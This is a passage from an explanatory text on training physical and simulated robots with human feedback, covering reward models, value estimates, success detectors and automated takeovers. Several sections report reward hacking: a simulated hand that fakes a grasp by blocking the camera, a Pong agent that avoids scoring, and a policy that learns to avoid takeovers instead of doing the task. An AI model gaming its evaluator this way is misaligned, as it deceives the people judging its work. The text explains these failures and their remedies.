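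Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copies the operators' corrections, was trained on the same kind of attempts. It did worse on both tasks than the policy it had started from, and its robot often hesitated as the operators had.

The tests were small, with 20 attempts per policy at the whiteboard and 30 at the toaster, so they give only weak support for placing the penalty after the adaptation. An otherwise identical version with the penalty at the start of the takeover succeeded in 50% of whiteboard attempts instead of 65%, a difference of three attempts. The robot also had no wrist cameras or sense of touch, and it didn't have to walk during the tasks.

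## Why progress reverses and how to steady it

In Zhao's study, the robot trained with HG-DAgger got worse at the knot-hanging task while people were still correcting it, because their corrections were poor. A robot can also get worse when its trainer makes no mistakes. To reduce the trainer's work, a learning program applies each signal to many situations, reuses old data and relies on its own estimates of what an action is worth. Each of these shortcuts can undo what the robot has learned.

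### One punishment that spreads

The program has to generalise from each reward or punishment, because otherwise it would need a separate lesson for every position in the room. Early in training, it has very few examples to generalise from. Until Nexi's program had stored four examples of an action, it predicted the reward for that action from the single most similar one. Suppose Nexi drives forward, nearly hits the object and gets −1. With no other examples, the prediction for driving forward would be −1 everywhere, so the robot would stand still even with the object on the far side of the room. Punishing it for standing still might not help, because both actions would then have a prediction of −1 (leaving turns aside), and Nexi settled ties by repeating its last action.

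Knox and colleagues reduced this risk by multiplying each stored reward by

max(1 − d/2, 1/(1 + 5d))

where d is the distance between the stored situation and the current one, with both measurements scaled to run from 0 to 1. At a distance of 1, the punishment for driving forward shrinks from −1 to −0.5. One press of "bad" for standing still is then enough to make driving forward the better choice. The correction is mild, though. Within the range of situations the robot has already met, d can't exceed 1.41, so at least 29% of the punishment always remains. The researchers didn't train Nexi without this rule, so nobody knows how much it helped.

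### When the trainer becomes stricter

Praise can also make a robot worse. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case where TAMER consistently unlearned a behaviour just after being rewarded for it. They taught the TurtleBot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses that the program added up into one large reward. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

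The robot did this because TAMER treats each press as a measurement of the value it should have predicted. Suppose that, with both objects in view, the program predicts 2.5 for staying and 2.4 for driving. A single +1 for staying gives an error of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction for staying falls by 0.3 to 2.2, which is below the prediction for driving. A trainer who gives less praise as her standards rise would have the same effect.

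COACH avoids this because any positive press makes the action more likely. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with the advantage feedback it was designed for. They proved that a variant, episodic COACH, converges with advantage feedback, with feedback that works like an ordinary reward, and with feedback on whether an action fits the policy the trainer wants.

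A robot can keep learning from outdated rewards in its stored experience after its trainer's standard has changed. Suppose a walking robot shuffles at first, and a reward model trained on the trainer's early choices gives each shuffling step 0.8. Once the robot has taken some proper steps, she prefers those, and the updated model gives shuffling 0.2 and walking 0.7. If the stored experience contains 9,000 shuffling steps labelled 0.8 and 1,000 labelled 0.2, the average reward for shuffling is 0.74. Shuffling therefore still appears better than walking, even though the latest reward model scores it lower.

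*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) removed the contradiction by recomputing every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. In the example, all 10,000 shuffling steps would get 0.2. Earlier systems mostly avoided the problem by learning only from the current policy's latest actions, which wastes most of the robot's practice. People can hardly choose between two clips of random twitching, so in PEBBLE the robot also explores before people compare any clips, earning rewards for reaching states unlike those it has visited.

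Recomputing the rewards considerably improved how a simulated four-legged robot walked, and having the robot explore first improved it further. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated trainer, robots trained with PEBBLE did as well on three walking tasks as robots that received the true reward. The researchers also gave feedback themselves, for an hour at most. A two-legged robot trained on a hand-written reward had earned top scores by walking on one leg. It learned to use both legs from 200 human choices.

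All these tests were in simulation. Recomputing removes contradictions from the stored rewards, but the reward model still learns from every choice the trainer has made, including any she now disagrees with. *Pref-GUIDE* avoids this by comparing only feedback given within the same five seconds.

### Values that are too good to be true

A value function has to guess the value of actions the robot has hardly tried. Some guesses are too high and some too low, but the policy looks for the highest one. Suppose several untried actions are all really worth 0, and each guess is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The highest of n guesses is then on average

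1 − 2 × 0.5ⁿ

This is 0.5 for two actions and 0.998 for ten. The program uses the inflated value to update the value of the previous action, and then of the one before that. In bad cases the estimates keep raising each other without limit.

A robot could correct an inflated value by trying the action and getting a worse result than predicted, but physical trials are slow, and the program may update its estimates many times between them. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that physical robot arms kept returning to bad positions during training, even after repeated human corrections. It attributes this to overrated values and lists the scarcity of new data relative to the number of updates among the causes.

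The usual remedy is to train two value functions and use the lower of their estimates for each action. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* that this can be too cautious. In simulations of a large maze and a humanoid walking task, the robot did well only after they stopped using the lower estimate.

Their own method, RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), relies mainly on layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a limited overall size. The value of any action then obeys

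|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights in the network's last layer, the square root of the sum of their squares. With two weights of 3 and 4, no action can have a value above 5, however strange it is. The weights can still grow in training, but an untried action is unlikely to get a value far above those in the data. Unlike a rule that keeps the robot close to its demonstrations, this doesn't stop it from exploring.

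Ball and colleagues tested the effect on three simulated tasks for a robot hand: spinning a pen, opening a door and moving a ball. Starting from only 22 human demonstrations, RLPD did better than earlier methods that had used a much larger dataset. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of the three tasks. This is strong evidence that layer normalisation helps when demonstrations are few and rewards are rare, as they usually are for a robot trainer.

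### Too much practice on the first attempts

Engineers try to get as much learning as they can from each step of physical practice, because those steps are hard to collect. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, uses the RLPD algorithm partly because it allows several updates per step. But Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that too many updates on the first few attempts can do lasting harm.

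Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one version, the program collected 100 steps of experience and updated its networks on them 100,000 times before training continued normally. The robot never recovered, even after almost a million new steps. Normal training wouldn't use so many updates on so little data, but a program that made only nine updates per step also failed. When the researchers gave that program's stored experience to a fresh copy, the copy quickly learned to run nearly as well as possible. The failed program had collected good enough data but had lost the ability to learn from it.

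Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to replace the numbers in the network's last layers with random ones at regular intervals, while keeping all the stored experience. They call this resetting, which here doesn't mean returning the robot to its starting position. For small networks, they reset every layer. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the average score on a set of simulated movement tasks. In one run where the robot had to swing up a pole, about 2% of the stored attempts had reached the goal, yet the program had learned nothing from them. With resets, it learned the task almost perfectly. Resets also fixed runs in which value estimates had grown out of control and ordinary training had failed to bring them down, even after hundreds of thousands of steps.

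After a restart, the robot performs badly again for a short time. In simulation it recovered within a few thousand steps, but at ten actions a second, 3,000 steps would mean five minutes of a physical arm moving badly. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the restarted network on stored data before it acts, which an engineer could do while the arm is switched off. Restarts would also have to come sooner. They restarted these networks every 200,000 steps, or about every five and a half hours at ten actions a second, and most of HIL-SERL's robots had finished training long before that.

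RLPD instead addresses the same problem by training ten value functions together, so that any one network that overfits to early data has less influence. In Ball and colleagues' tests, this worked better than two common ways of preventing a network from memorising its data: switching off random parts of it (dropout) and keeping its weights small. Neither team tried its method on a physical robot.

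### New lessons that overwrite old ones

The TurtleBot trained with TAMER forgot what it knew about the ball while learning about the cylinder. This can happen whenever two lessons share an adjustable number. Suppose the predicted reward for driving forward is the sum of a general number and one number for each object in view, all starting at 0. The trainer first teaches the robot not to drive at the ball. The prediction has to fall to −1, so the general number and the ball's number each become −0.5.

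Next she teaches it to drive to the cylinder, which needs a prediction of +1. The program starts from −0.5, so it has to add 1.5. It splits this equally between the general number, which rises to 0.25, and the cylinder's number, which rises to 0.75. The prediction for driving at the ball has now gone from −1 to 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Three quarters of the first lesson has been lost, although she hasn't pressed a button about the ball since. If the program had kept practising both lessons together, it would have settled on 0 for the general number, −1 for the ball and +1 for the cylinder, which satisfies both.

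*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to larger neural networks, attributes some forgetting to methods that ignore how people give feedback. Changing the learning rule may therefore help, but the failure in the example above would occur under any rule that trained only on the newest lesson.

Like HIL-SERL, RLPD draws half of each training batch from earlier recordings so that the program keeps practising old lessons. Ball and colleagues compared this with mixing old and new data in one store and drawing batches from that. On the pen task, the equal split gave the program more examples of success to learn from, and on the door task it made results steadier. When there was a large amount of mediocre earlier data, the robot started well with the single store, but its progress then suffered because its own new experience made up too little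 of each batch.

The exact proportion of earlier data mattered little. Using 25% slightly improved the final result on one walking task, but made learning slower and less reliable when rewards were rare. These experiments measured how well and how steadily robots learned a single task, not whether they kept an old skill while learning another, so they are only indirect evidence that balanced sampling prevents forgetting.

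### Takeovers that come too early or too late

A trainer also contradicts herself when she takes over at a slightly different moment each time. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of failed attempts by π0, an early model from Physical Intelligence. Two operators watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, long enough for a fast arm to make dozens of movements. The operators were marking videos rather than supervising a robot, and they knew after the first viewing what was coming, so their timing in live training may differ.

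Zhang and colleagues give the robot +10 for success and −1 for the step just before a takeover. In simulation it also gets −1 for a safety violation, such as leaving its working area. The discount factor is 0.97. Suppose the robot makes a movement 20 steps before success. If the trainer lets it continue, the total discounted reward, called the return, is 10 × 0.97²⁰, or about 5.4. If she takes over at the next step and steers it to success in the same time, the return is 4.4. If she takes over and time then runs out, it is −1. An ordinary value function would learn the average of these returns, 2.9 if all three are equally common, although no attempt has that return.

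GAINS learns the spread of returns as well as the average:

1. Two networks each estimate 25 quantiles of the return for an action. A quantile is a value that a given share of the results fall below.
2. After each step, the program pools the 50 quantiles for the next action and discards the two highest, as a guard against overrated values. It discounts the rest and adds the latest reward, which gives 48 targets.
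3. It moves every quantile towards these targets. For the 10% quantile, targets below the estimate count nine times as much as targets above it, which keeps that estimate near the bottom of the range.
4. To choose a movement, it draws several candidates from the policy, averages the lower quantiles of each and takes the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose a hard push has led to returns of 8, 8, 8 and −1, and a gentle push has always led to 5. The hard push has the higher average, 5.75 to 5, but the lower half of its returns averages only 3.5, so GAINS chooses the gentle push. Depending on the task, GAINS averages the lowest 50% or 70% of the quantiles. Using only the lowest 10% slowed learning when the robot had to pick up a cube, and using the lowest 90% brought the final success rate below 80% when it had to arrange boxes.

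The researchers compared GAINS with RLIF, HIL-SERL and two methods that rely more on imitation, on four simulated tasks. GAINS succeeded 94% of the time at arranging boxes, compared with 50% for RLIF and 27% for HIL-SERL if the reported differences are in percentage points, as seems likely. GAINS was also clearly better at straightening a rope, but one of the imitation methods did about as well at picking up a cube and opening a cabinet. Across all four tasks, GAINS recovered from sudden disturbances 80.3% of the time.

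In these simulations, people decided when to intervene, but trained expert policies made the corrections, so poor human steering did not affect the results. For the box and rope tasks, where GAINS did best, Zhang and colleagues had trained those experts with GAINS, using detailed programmed rewards. Their corrections may therefore suit GAINS better than they suit the other methods.

The tests on physical robots don't have this weakness, because people did the steering. One arm had to pick up a spoon and another had to insert a USB plug, each with two cameras and 20 demonstrations. GAINS reached more than 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes and ended up faster than the people in the demonstrations. The success rate at any moment covers only the last ten training attempts, averaged over three runs, and every assisted attempt counts as a failure. RLIF did badly with the plug, probably because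 the trainer couldn't see the contact clearly and took over late.

It is less certain that GAINS does better because it handles bad timing. On the box task, choosing movements without the cautious average lowered success by 13.4% and led to 28 more safety violations during training. A simpler change had a larger effect on success. Standard versions of the method limit how much any single large error can change the estimates, which weakens the effect of the rare +10 reward for success. GAINS raises the limit to match that reward, and without this change, success fell by 30.7%. The robot then had fewer safety violations, but mainly because it made too little progress to commit them. Nobody tested the timing explanation directly by training the same robot with consistent and inconsistent takeovers.

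### Saving the best version

Zhang and colleagues also ran RLIF in its original form, without a reward for success. On the cabinet task, RLIF improved for about 3,000 steps and then got rapidly worse, because it was learning to avoid takeovers without learning to open the cabinet. Adding a reward for success prevented the decline. Saving a copy of the policy around step 3,000 would at least have preserved the best version.

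A saved copy, or checkpoint, should include the value function and the reward model as well as the policy, since a restored policy would soon go wrong again under a faulty value function. Before restoring a checkpoint, the trainer also needs to know that the robot has really got worse. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time will, by chance, score six or fewer out of ten in 12% of tests, but twelve or fewer out of twenty in only 3%. Twenty attempts at 30 seconds each take ten minutes, which is usually less time than retraining a skill.

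### What to check during a session

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stands still, or avoids one action everywhere | An early punishment has spread | Look at the prediction for that action in situations far from the punishment | Pull distant predictions towards zero, and reward the action where it is safe |
| The robot stops doing something right after praise for it | The press was weaker than the reward the program predicted | Compare the press with the prediction | Keep rewards equally strong, or use COACH |
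| The robot returns to a habit the trainer no longer approves of | Stored rewards reflect her old standard | Score old recordings with the latest reward model | Recompute all stored rewards, and compare only recent judgements with each other |
| Predicted values rise while success falls | The value function overrates untried actions | See whether any value exceeds the highest return possible | Layer normalisation, or the lower of two estimates if that isn't too cautious |
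| Successes are in storage, but the robot doesn't improve | Too many updates on early attempts | Train a fresh network on the same data | Restart the last layers, keep the data and train before the robot moves again |
| An old skill fails after a new lesson | The new lesson has overwritten it | Test the old skill again | Mix old and new data equally, or restore a saved copy |
| The robot circles or paces and seems content | A loop pays more than finishing (a positive circuit) | Add up the reward for one loop | Lower the discount factor, or treat the task as continuing |
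| Takeovers become rarer, but unaided success doesn't rise | The robot is only avoiding takeovers | Count successes without help | Add a reward for success |
| The same movement sometimes leads to a takeover and sometimes doesn't | The trainer's timing varies | Have her mark the same recordings twice | Agree on when to step in, or learn the spread of returns as GAINS does |
| One short test goes badly | Possibly chance | Run at least 20 attempts | Change nothing until the second result is in |

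## Replacing the trainer's judgement with a learned one

Testing a policy over 20 attempts gives the trainer 20 more results to judge, and the robot produces far more behaviour while practising than she can watch. A reward model trained on a small sample of her judgements can do most of the judging for her, as in PEBBLE, which builds on a 2017 experiment.

### Nine hundred choices for a backflip

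Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots without giving them the true reward. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The robot practised, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program cut clips of one to two seconds from this practice and showed them to a person in pairs. She picked the better clip, called them equal or said she couldn't compare them.
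3. The reward model adjusted its predictions to fit all her choices so far.

The reward model predicts a reward for every step of a clip. If these add up to R_A for clip A and R_B for clip B, the predicted probability that she will prefer A is

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B. The probability that she picks A is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. If she picks B and the step size is 0.2, A's total falls by 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.146 and B's rises by the same amount, which lowers the probability for A to 67%. If she picks A, A's total rises by only 0.054 and B's falls by the same amount. Chess ratings work in much the same way, changing more after an unexpected result than after an expected one.

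People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which turns the 73% into 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

Christiano and colleagues also tried to ask only useful questions. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the choices. The program considered about ten pairs for each one it showed, and chose those for which the models' predictions differed most. If the predicted chances of A winning were 10%, 50% and 90% for one pair, and 70% each for another, the program would show the first. On some tasks, though, this did worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers call the method a crude approximation, and suggest asking instead about the pairs whose answers would be most useful to the learner.

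The contractors who compared the clips took three to five seconds per pair. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 choices, or 35 to 58 minutes of work, were enough to train a robot nearly as well as the true reward did, though training was less steady. Each result with human choices comes from a single run, and on two of the tasks one of the researchers did the judging. On a task with a four-legged robot, people's choices worked better than those of a program that knew the true reward. The researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and that preference turned out to help training.

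A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which no ready-made reward existed. This took 900 choices and less than an hour of the researchers' time. According to OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The 900 pairs of clips contain between half an hour and an hour of footage, so the reward model alone scored the other 69 hours or more. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

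A physical robot would need almost three days of non-stop practice to collect 70 hours of experience, and somebody would have to reset it whenever it fell. A learned judge therefore reduces how much the trainer has to judge, but not how much the robot has to practise. Practice is less of a problem for a program that produces text, and AI companies later used the method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models.

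### The hand in front of the camera

One of the 2017 robots, a simulated hand, was supposed to grasp an object but learned to fake the grasp by moving between the object and the camera. People judged it from that single camera view, so they thought it was grasping the object and approved the clips. The reward model correctly learned to predict their approval. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

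The people made the error in this case, but a reward model also makes its own errors, because a few hundred choices cover very little of what a robot can do. Training favours whatever scores highly, including behaviour that scores highly because of either kind of error. Suppose a robot early in training succeeds in 20% of its real attempts to grasp, and the reward model recognises every success but also mistakes a hand in front of the camera for a grasp 90% of the time. If each recognised grasp is given a reward of 1, real attempts receive an average reward of 0.2, while placing the hand in front of the camera receives 0.9. The robot has no other information about what the trainer wants, so it will stop trying to grasp.

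The judge could have scored very well on a test beforehand. If only one recording in a thousand showed the hand in that position, the error would have lowered its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. But training makes that position common, and the judge is then wrong most of the time. Value estimates that are too high mislead a policy in the same way.

Fresh judgements help because they cover the robot's new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tested a reward model that learned only from choices made at the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies were very long. A person who saw clips of these rallies could have marked them down. The trainer therefore can't give all her judgements at the start, but she can give fewer as training goes on. In the main experiments, the rate of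 questions halved each time the total amount of practice doubled.

A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. Physical checks are harder to fake because they don't depend on how things look. For example, a robot can try to lift the object, or check whether its gripper has closed completely, which would mean it is empty. Each check rules out only some kinds of false success, so a trainer still needs to watch some of the high-scoring attempts.

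### Judges that come ready-made

In 2017, the reward model was trained from scratch for each task. Researchers now usually start with a vision-language model, a large neural network that can answer questions about images and text. The trainer describes the task in words, and the model scores a video of the robot's attempt. A model that only classifies the attempt as a success or failure is called a success detector.

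These models need examples of failure to learn from, but collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes this shortage as a severe limit on how well failure detectors work in new situations, and produces failures automatically by altering successful movements. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) keeps the videos and changes the instructions. For example, it turns a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot into a failure by pairing it with the instruction to clean the pot. It also cuts successful videos short, so that the task is only partly done.

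Lee and colleagues used about 45,000 examples to train a judge that scores attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). They tested it and 21 other vision-language models on 2,831 videos whose scores a person had checked. Their judge was off by 0.67 points on average, slightly better than the best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics, was off by 0.91. All the judges were less accurate on some recordings than on others, and the new one was off by 1.39 points on recordings of one two-armed robot. In a smaller version of the judge, leaving the artificial failures out of the training examples raised the average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

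The researchers then trained a physical arm on its scores. The arm started with a policy that had learned many other tasks from demonstrations, and practised for 6,000 steps on each of two new tasks. Success rates over 20 trials were as follows:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None, before practice | 5% | 10% |
| A person marking success | 75% | 90% |
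| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

An episode lasted at most 70 steps, so the person had to mark at least 86 attempts per task. The learned judge removed that work and still produced most of the improvement. Its robot succeeded 10 times out of 20 with the monkey, compared with 15 times for the human-trained robot, a difference that could be chance. The gap between the two learned judges is too large to be chance. The less accurate judge's error was only 0.24 points higher (0.91 instead of 0.67), yet it taught the robot almost nothing on the monkey task.

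*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a learned judge that scores a robot's progress during an attempt. On four physical tasks, the success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. Human help during practice improved sample efficiency by a further 50% and raised the success rate to up to 100%.

### When most reported successes are false

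A success detector can miss a real success or report a false one. Researchers often combine the two in one figure, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes it recognises and the share of failures it recognises. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, measured it for a success detector of his own and for several other models. His detector looks at ten images from the main camera, plus the final image from any other cameras:

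| Judge | Familiar type of robot, 268 attempts | Unfamiliar labs and robots, 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The same model before its training on robot videos | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got only four images per attempt, so the comparison is unfair to them. Chen had also looked at the test results while developing his detector. The drop between the columns is still clear for every judge. Training on robot videos helped with the robot in those videos but not with unfamiliar robots.

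An accuracy of 95% sounds high enough to replace a trainer, but it depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose the robot succeeds in 1% of its attempts and the detector is right 95.2% of the time about successes and failures alike. In 1,000 attempts, it recognises 9.5 of the ten successes on average, but it also reports 47.5 of the 990 failures as successes. Five out of six reported successes are then false. The same calculation for other success rates gives these shares:

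| Robot's true success rate | False share of reported successes, 95.2% accuracy | False share of reported successes, 78.2% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 97% |
| 10% | 31% | 72% |
| 50% | 5% | 22% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 3% |

A learned judge is therefore least reliable early in training, so a person should check at least the reported successes until the robot succeeds fairly often. This is little work at first, since the better detector would report only about 57 successes in 1,000 attempts. The table assumes that both kinds of error are equally common. But RoboJev's probabilities tended to be too low on unfamiliar robots, so with those it probably reports fewer false successes and misses more real ones than the table shows.

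An engineer can also make a judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model judged too many failed attempts successful when it answered only yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80% substantially reduced these errors. But the yes-or-no version had missed 7 of 22 real successes, and a stricter threshold can't recover those. When a robot is just starting to learn, each missed success may waste an hour of practice.

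Some videos don't show whether the robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 clips that robot owners had published, and the person couldn't tell in 65 of them. Images from earlier in the attempt help. On unfamiliar robots, RoboJev gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time when given the full set of images, but 78% of the time when given only the final image.

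A detector like this takes only about a quarter of a second and 0.02 cents of computing per attempt. However, Chen hasn't yet trained a robot on its judgements, and he warns that a policy could exploit its errors. He measured its accuracy on robots that hadn't been trained this way, so his figures can't show how accurate it would be on one that had. The tests with the monkey and the drawer are better evidence on this point, because those robots were trained on learned judgements and still got better at the real task.

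### Programs that decide when to take over

A learned judge can also replace the judgement behind a takeover. In HIL-SERL, the trainer had to notice when the robot was stuck and then steer it out. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, gave both jobs to a program. Its value function learns from recordings of earlier attempts. In a successful recording, the target value rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and in a failed one it stays at 0. The value V is therefore an estimate of progress, and the program takes over when progress stalls. It looks at the last eight steps and estimates

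risk = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − rise in V at i steps ago), for i = 0 to 7

The program takes over when the risk is zero or more. If V has stayed at 0.4 for eight steps, each step falls short by 0.005 and the risk is 0.017, so the program takes over. If V has been rising by 0.01 per step to reach 0.4, the risk is −0.017 and the robot continues. A single bad step doesn't trigger a takeover if the others show enough progress, which is useful because a robot often has to back off briefly to get a better grip.

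The program then searches a store of 120 to 240 earlier situations for the one most like the current one. Each stored situation is paired with a better state that the robot reached later in the same attempt, and a recovery policy steers the robot towards the state paired with the closest match. If the value function rated a state too highly, the program might not step in when the robot was stuck. Deng and colleagues therefore use the lower of two value estimates and train the value function to give low values to states from failed attempts.

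Deng and colleagues added this program to HIL-SERL and tested it on a physical arm with five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. They report this as a 57% reduction in human interventions, but it counts steps rather than takeovers. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, which they report as an 8.6% improvement because they measure it relative to the 81%. With 20 attempts per task, the difference is seven more successes in 100 attempts, which could be chance.

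Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, automated takeovers without a learned judge. Their method, AutoSERL, compares the arm's position with a single recorded demonstration. A person marks two points on the recorded path: a safe place to retreat to, and a place where the robot is in firm contact with the object. The program then follows three rules:

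- If the arm is more than 2 centimetres from the relevant stretch of the path, move it to the nearest point there, unless that would take it backwards.
- If the arm is near the object and has moved less than 5 millimetres along the path in 20 steps, take it back to the safe point and replay the demonstration up to the contact point.
- Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, stop intervening.

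On six tasks, such as plugging in a USB stick and hanging up a spoon, the robot succeeded 50 times out of 50 after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL, with 20 demonstrations and a person making corrections, needed 6 to 70 minutes for the same result. After a clumsy demonstration of 99 steps, the robot learned to insert a plug in 54. Without the rule about stopping, success at opening a drawer peaked and then declined, because the robot came to rely on the corrections.

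In these comparisons, every episode began from the same position with the robot already holding the object it needed. The method doesn't need a person to steer the robot, but people still had to mark each success by hand.

### Choosing between several kinds of help

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), from the same university as the first UniIntervene, uses a program to choose between three controllers during training. The first is the robot's own policy, the second steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and the third is a task-specific program that locates the objects and combines ready-made movements such as approaching and gripping. The choosing program learns which controller leads to the most reward, after subtracting penalties for using help and for taking a long time.

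If help works well early on, the choosing program might use it all the time, and the robot's own policy would never get enough practice to catch up. UniIntervene++ therefore withholds help at regular intervals and measures how far the robot gets along the demonstrated path. After several good results in a row, it lengthens the periods without help.

Lin and colleagues compared the methods on five physical tasks:

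| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL did much worse here than in Liu and colleagues' own tests. When the gripper closed without catching a ring, AutoSERL moved the arm back to the path but didn't reopen the gripper, so the arm carried on without the ring. Liu and colleagues had designed the method for tasks in which the arm moves but the gripper doesn't need to open or close.

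The share of steps that people control also depends on who is supervising and how. On the whiteboard-wiping task, people controlled 30.5% of HIL-SERL's steps in the first UniIntervene study and 63.1% in the second, though both used the same type of arm and control knob. Because the share varies this much within one method, it is hard to conclude much from smaller differences between methods. The drop to 0.8% is too large for differences in supervision to explain, but no independent group has reproduced it.

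UniIntervene++ doesn't need less help overall. Across the five tasks, the robot still received assistance on 56% of training steps, nearly all of it from programs. As its unaided success at moving a ring rose from zero to 88%, the share of time its own policy was in control rose from 36% to 91%. When Lin and colleagues removed the task-specific program, success stayed at zero on both tasks they tested. When they kept all three controllers but chose among them at random, with fixed probabilities, success still reached 75% and 80%, compared with 88% and 85% for the full method. The robot therefore got through the beginner stage mainly because it had a program that could already do much of the task.

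### The work left for people

| Method | Demonstrations | Judgements and preparation | Steering during practice | Safety watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between clips (backflip, 2017) | None | 900 choices | None | None, because it was a simulation |
| RoboReward | None for the new task | A description of the task | None | Still needed |
| UniIntervene | 20 per task | Recordings of successes and failures, including earlier takeovers | 14.6% of steps | Throughout |
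| AutoSERL | One | Two marked points, and a success mark for each attempt | None in its inventors' tests, 14.3% of steps in Lin's | Partly automatic, because the arm stays near a safe path |
| UniIntervene++ | A few, including one path to follow | A task-specific program, a way to locate objects and a success signal | 0.8% of steps | Throughout |

None of the four methods for physical robots automates resets. A person has to spread the towel flat again before the next attempt, unless the robot also learns to undo its own work.

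On the ring task, UniIntervene++ trained for about 131 minutes, and a person steered for 0.3% of the steps, or roughly 24 seconds. At HIL-SERL's rate of 39%, she would have steered for 51 minutes. In either case, the trainer had to stay for the full 131 minutes, because the arm could do something dangerous at any time, especially early in training, and she was there to stop it. A success detector can't take over this supervision. Chen points out that neither a low average error nor high confidence makes it a safety monitor, and his detector evaluates an attempt only after it ends.

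## How far the trainer can step back, and how to test it

With UniIntervene++, the trainer hardly steered at all but still had to watch the whole session. "Less feedback" can mean fewer corrections, fewer hours of watching or less responsibility for what the robot does, and these don't have to fall together. Suppose each attempt takes three minutes, and each one that goes wrong needs a 20-second takeover:

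| Attempts that go wrong | Average time between errors | Steering per hour | Watching per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | 3 min 20 s | 60 min |
| 10% | 30 minutes | 40 s | 60 min |
| 1% | 5 hours | 4 s | 60 min |
| 0.1% | 50 hours | 0.4 s | 60 min |

The trainer eventually does almost no steering, but she watches the robot as much as before until somebody decides it can work alone. Whoever then leaves it alone is still fully responsible for anything it breaks, and using the free time to run more robots adds to that responsibility.

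### Reasons to expect less feedback

Turing expected to come back only as an "inspector of schools", and there are good reasons to think a trainer could do the same. A better robot makes fewer mistakes for her to correct, as HIL-SERL's falling number of takeovers suggests. A reward model or value function also applies her earlier judgements to new attempts, which is how UniIntervene more than halved the share of steps under human control. Once the robot nearly always succeeds, marking another success adds little information.

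A robot can also become better at the task than the person correcting it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a project by Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, trained two-armed robots on five tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. Six people did each task by steering the same kind of robot. They succeeded about 81% of the time on average, while the trained robots succeeded 97% of the time. At packing the phone box, the people succeeded 75% of the time and the robots 98%. People would presumably do better with their own hands, but a trainer who takes over has to steer the robot. Once the robot is this good, copying her corrections could easily make it worse.

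### Reasons to keep watching

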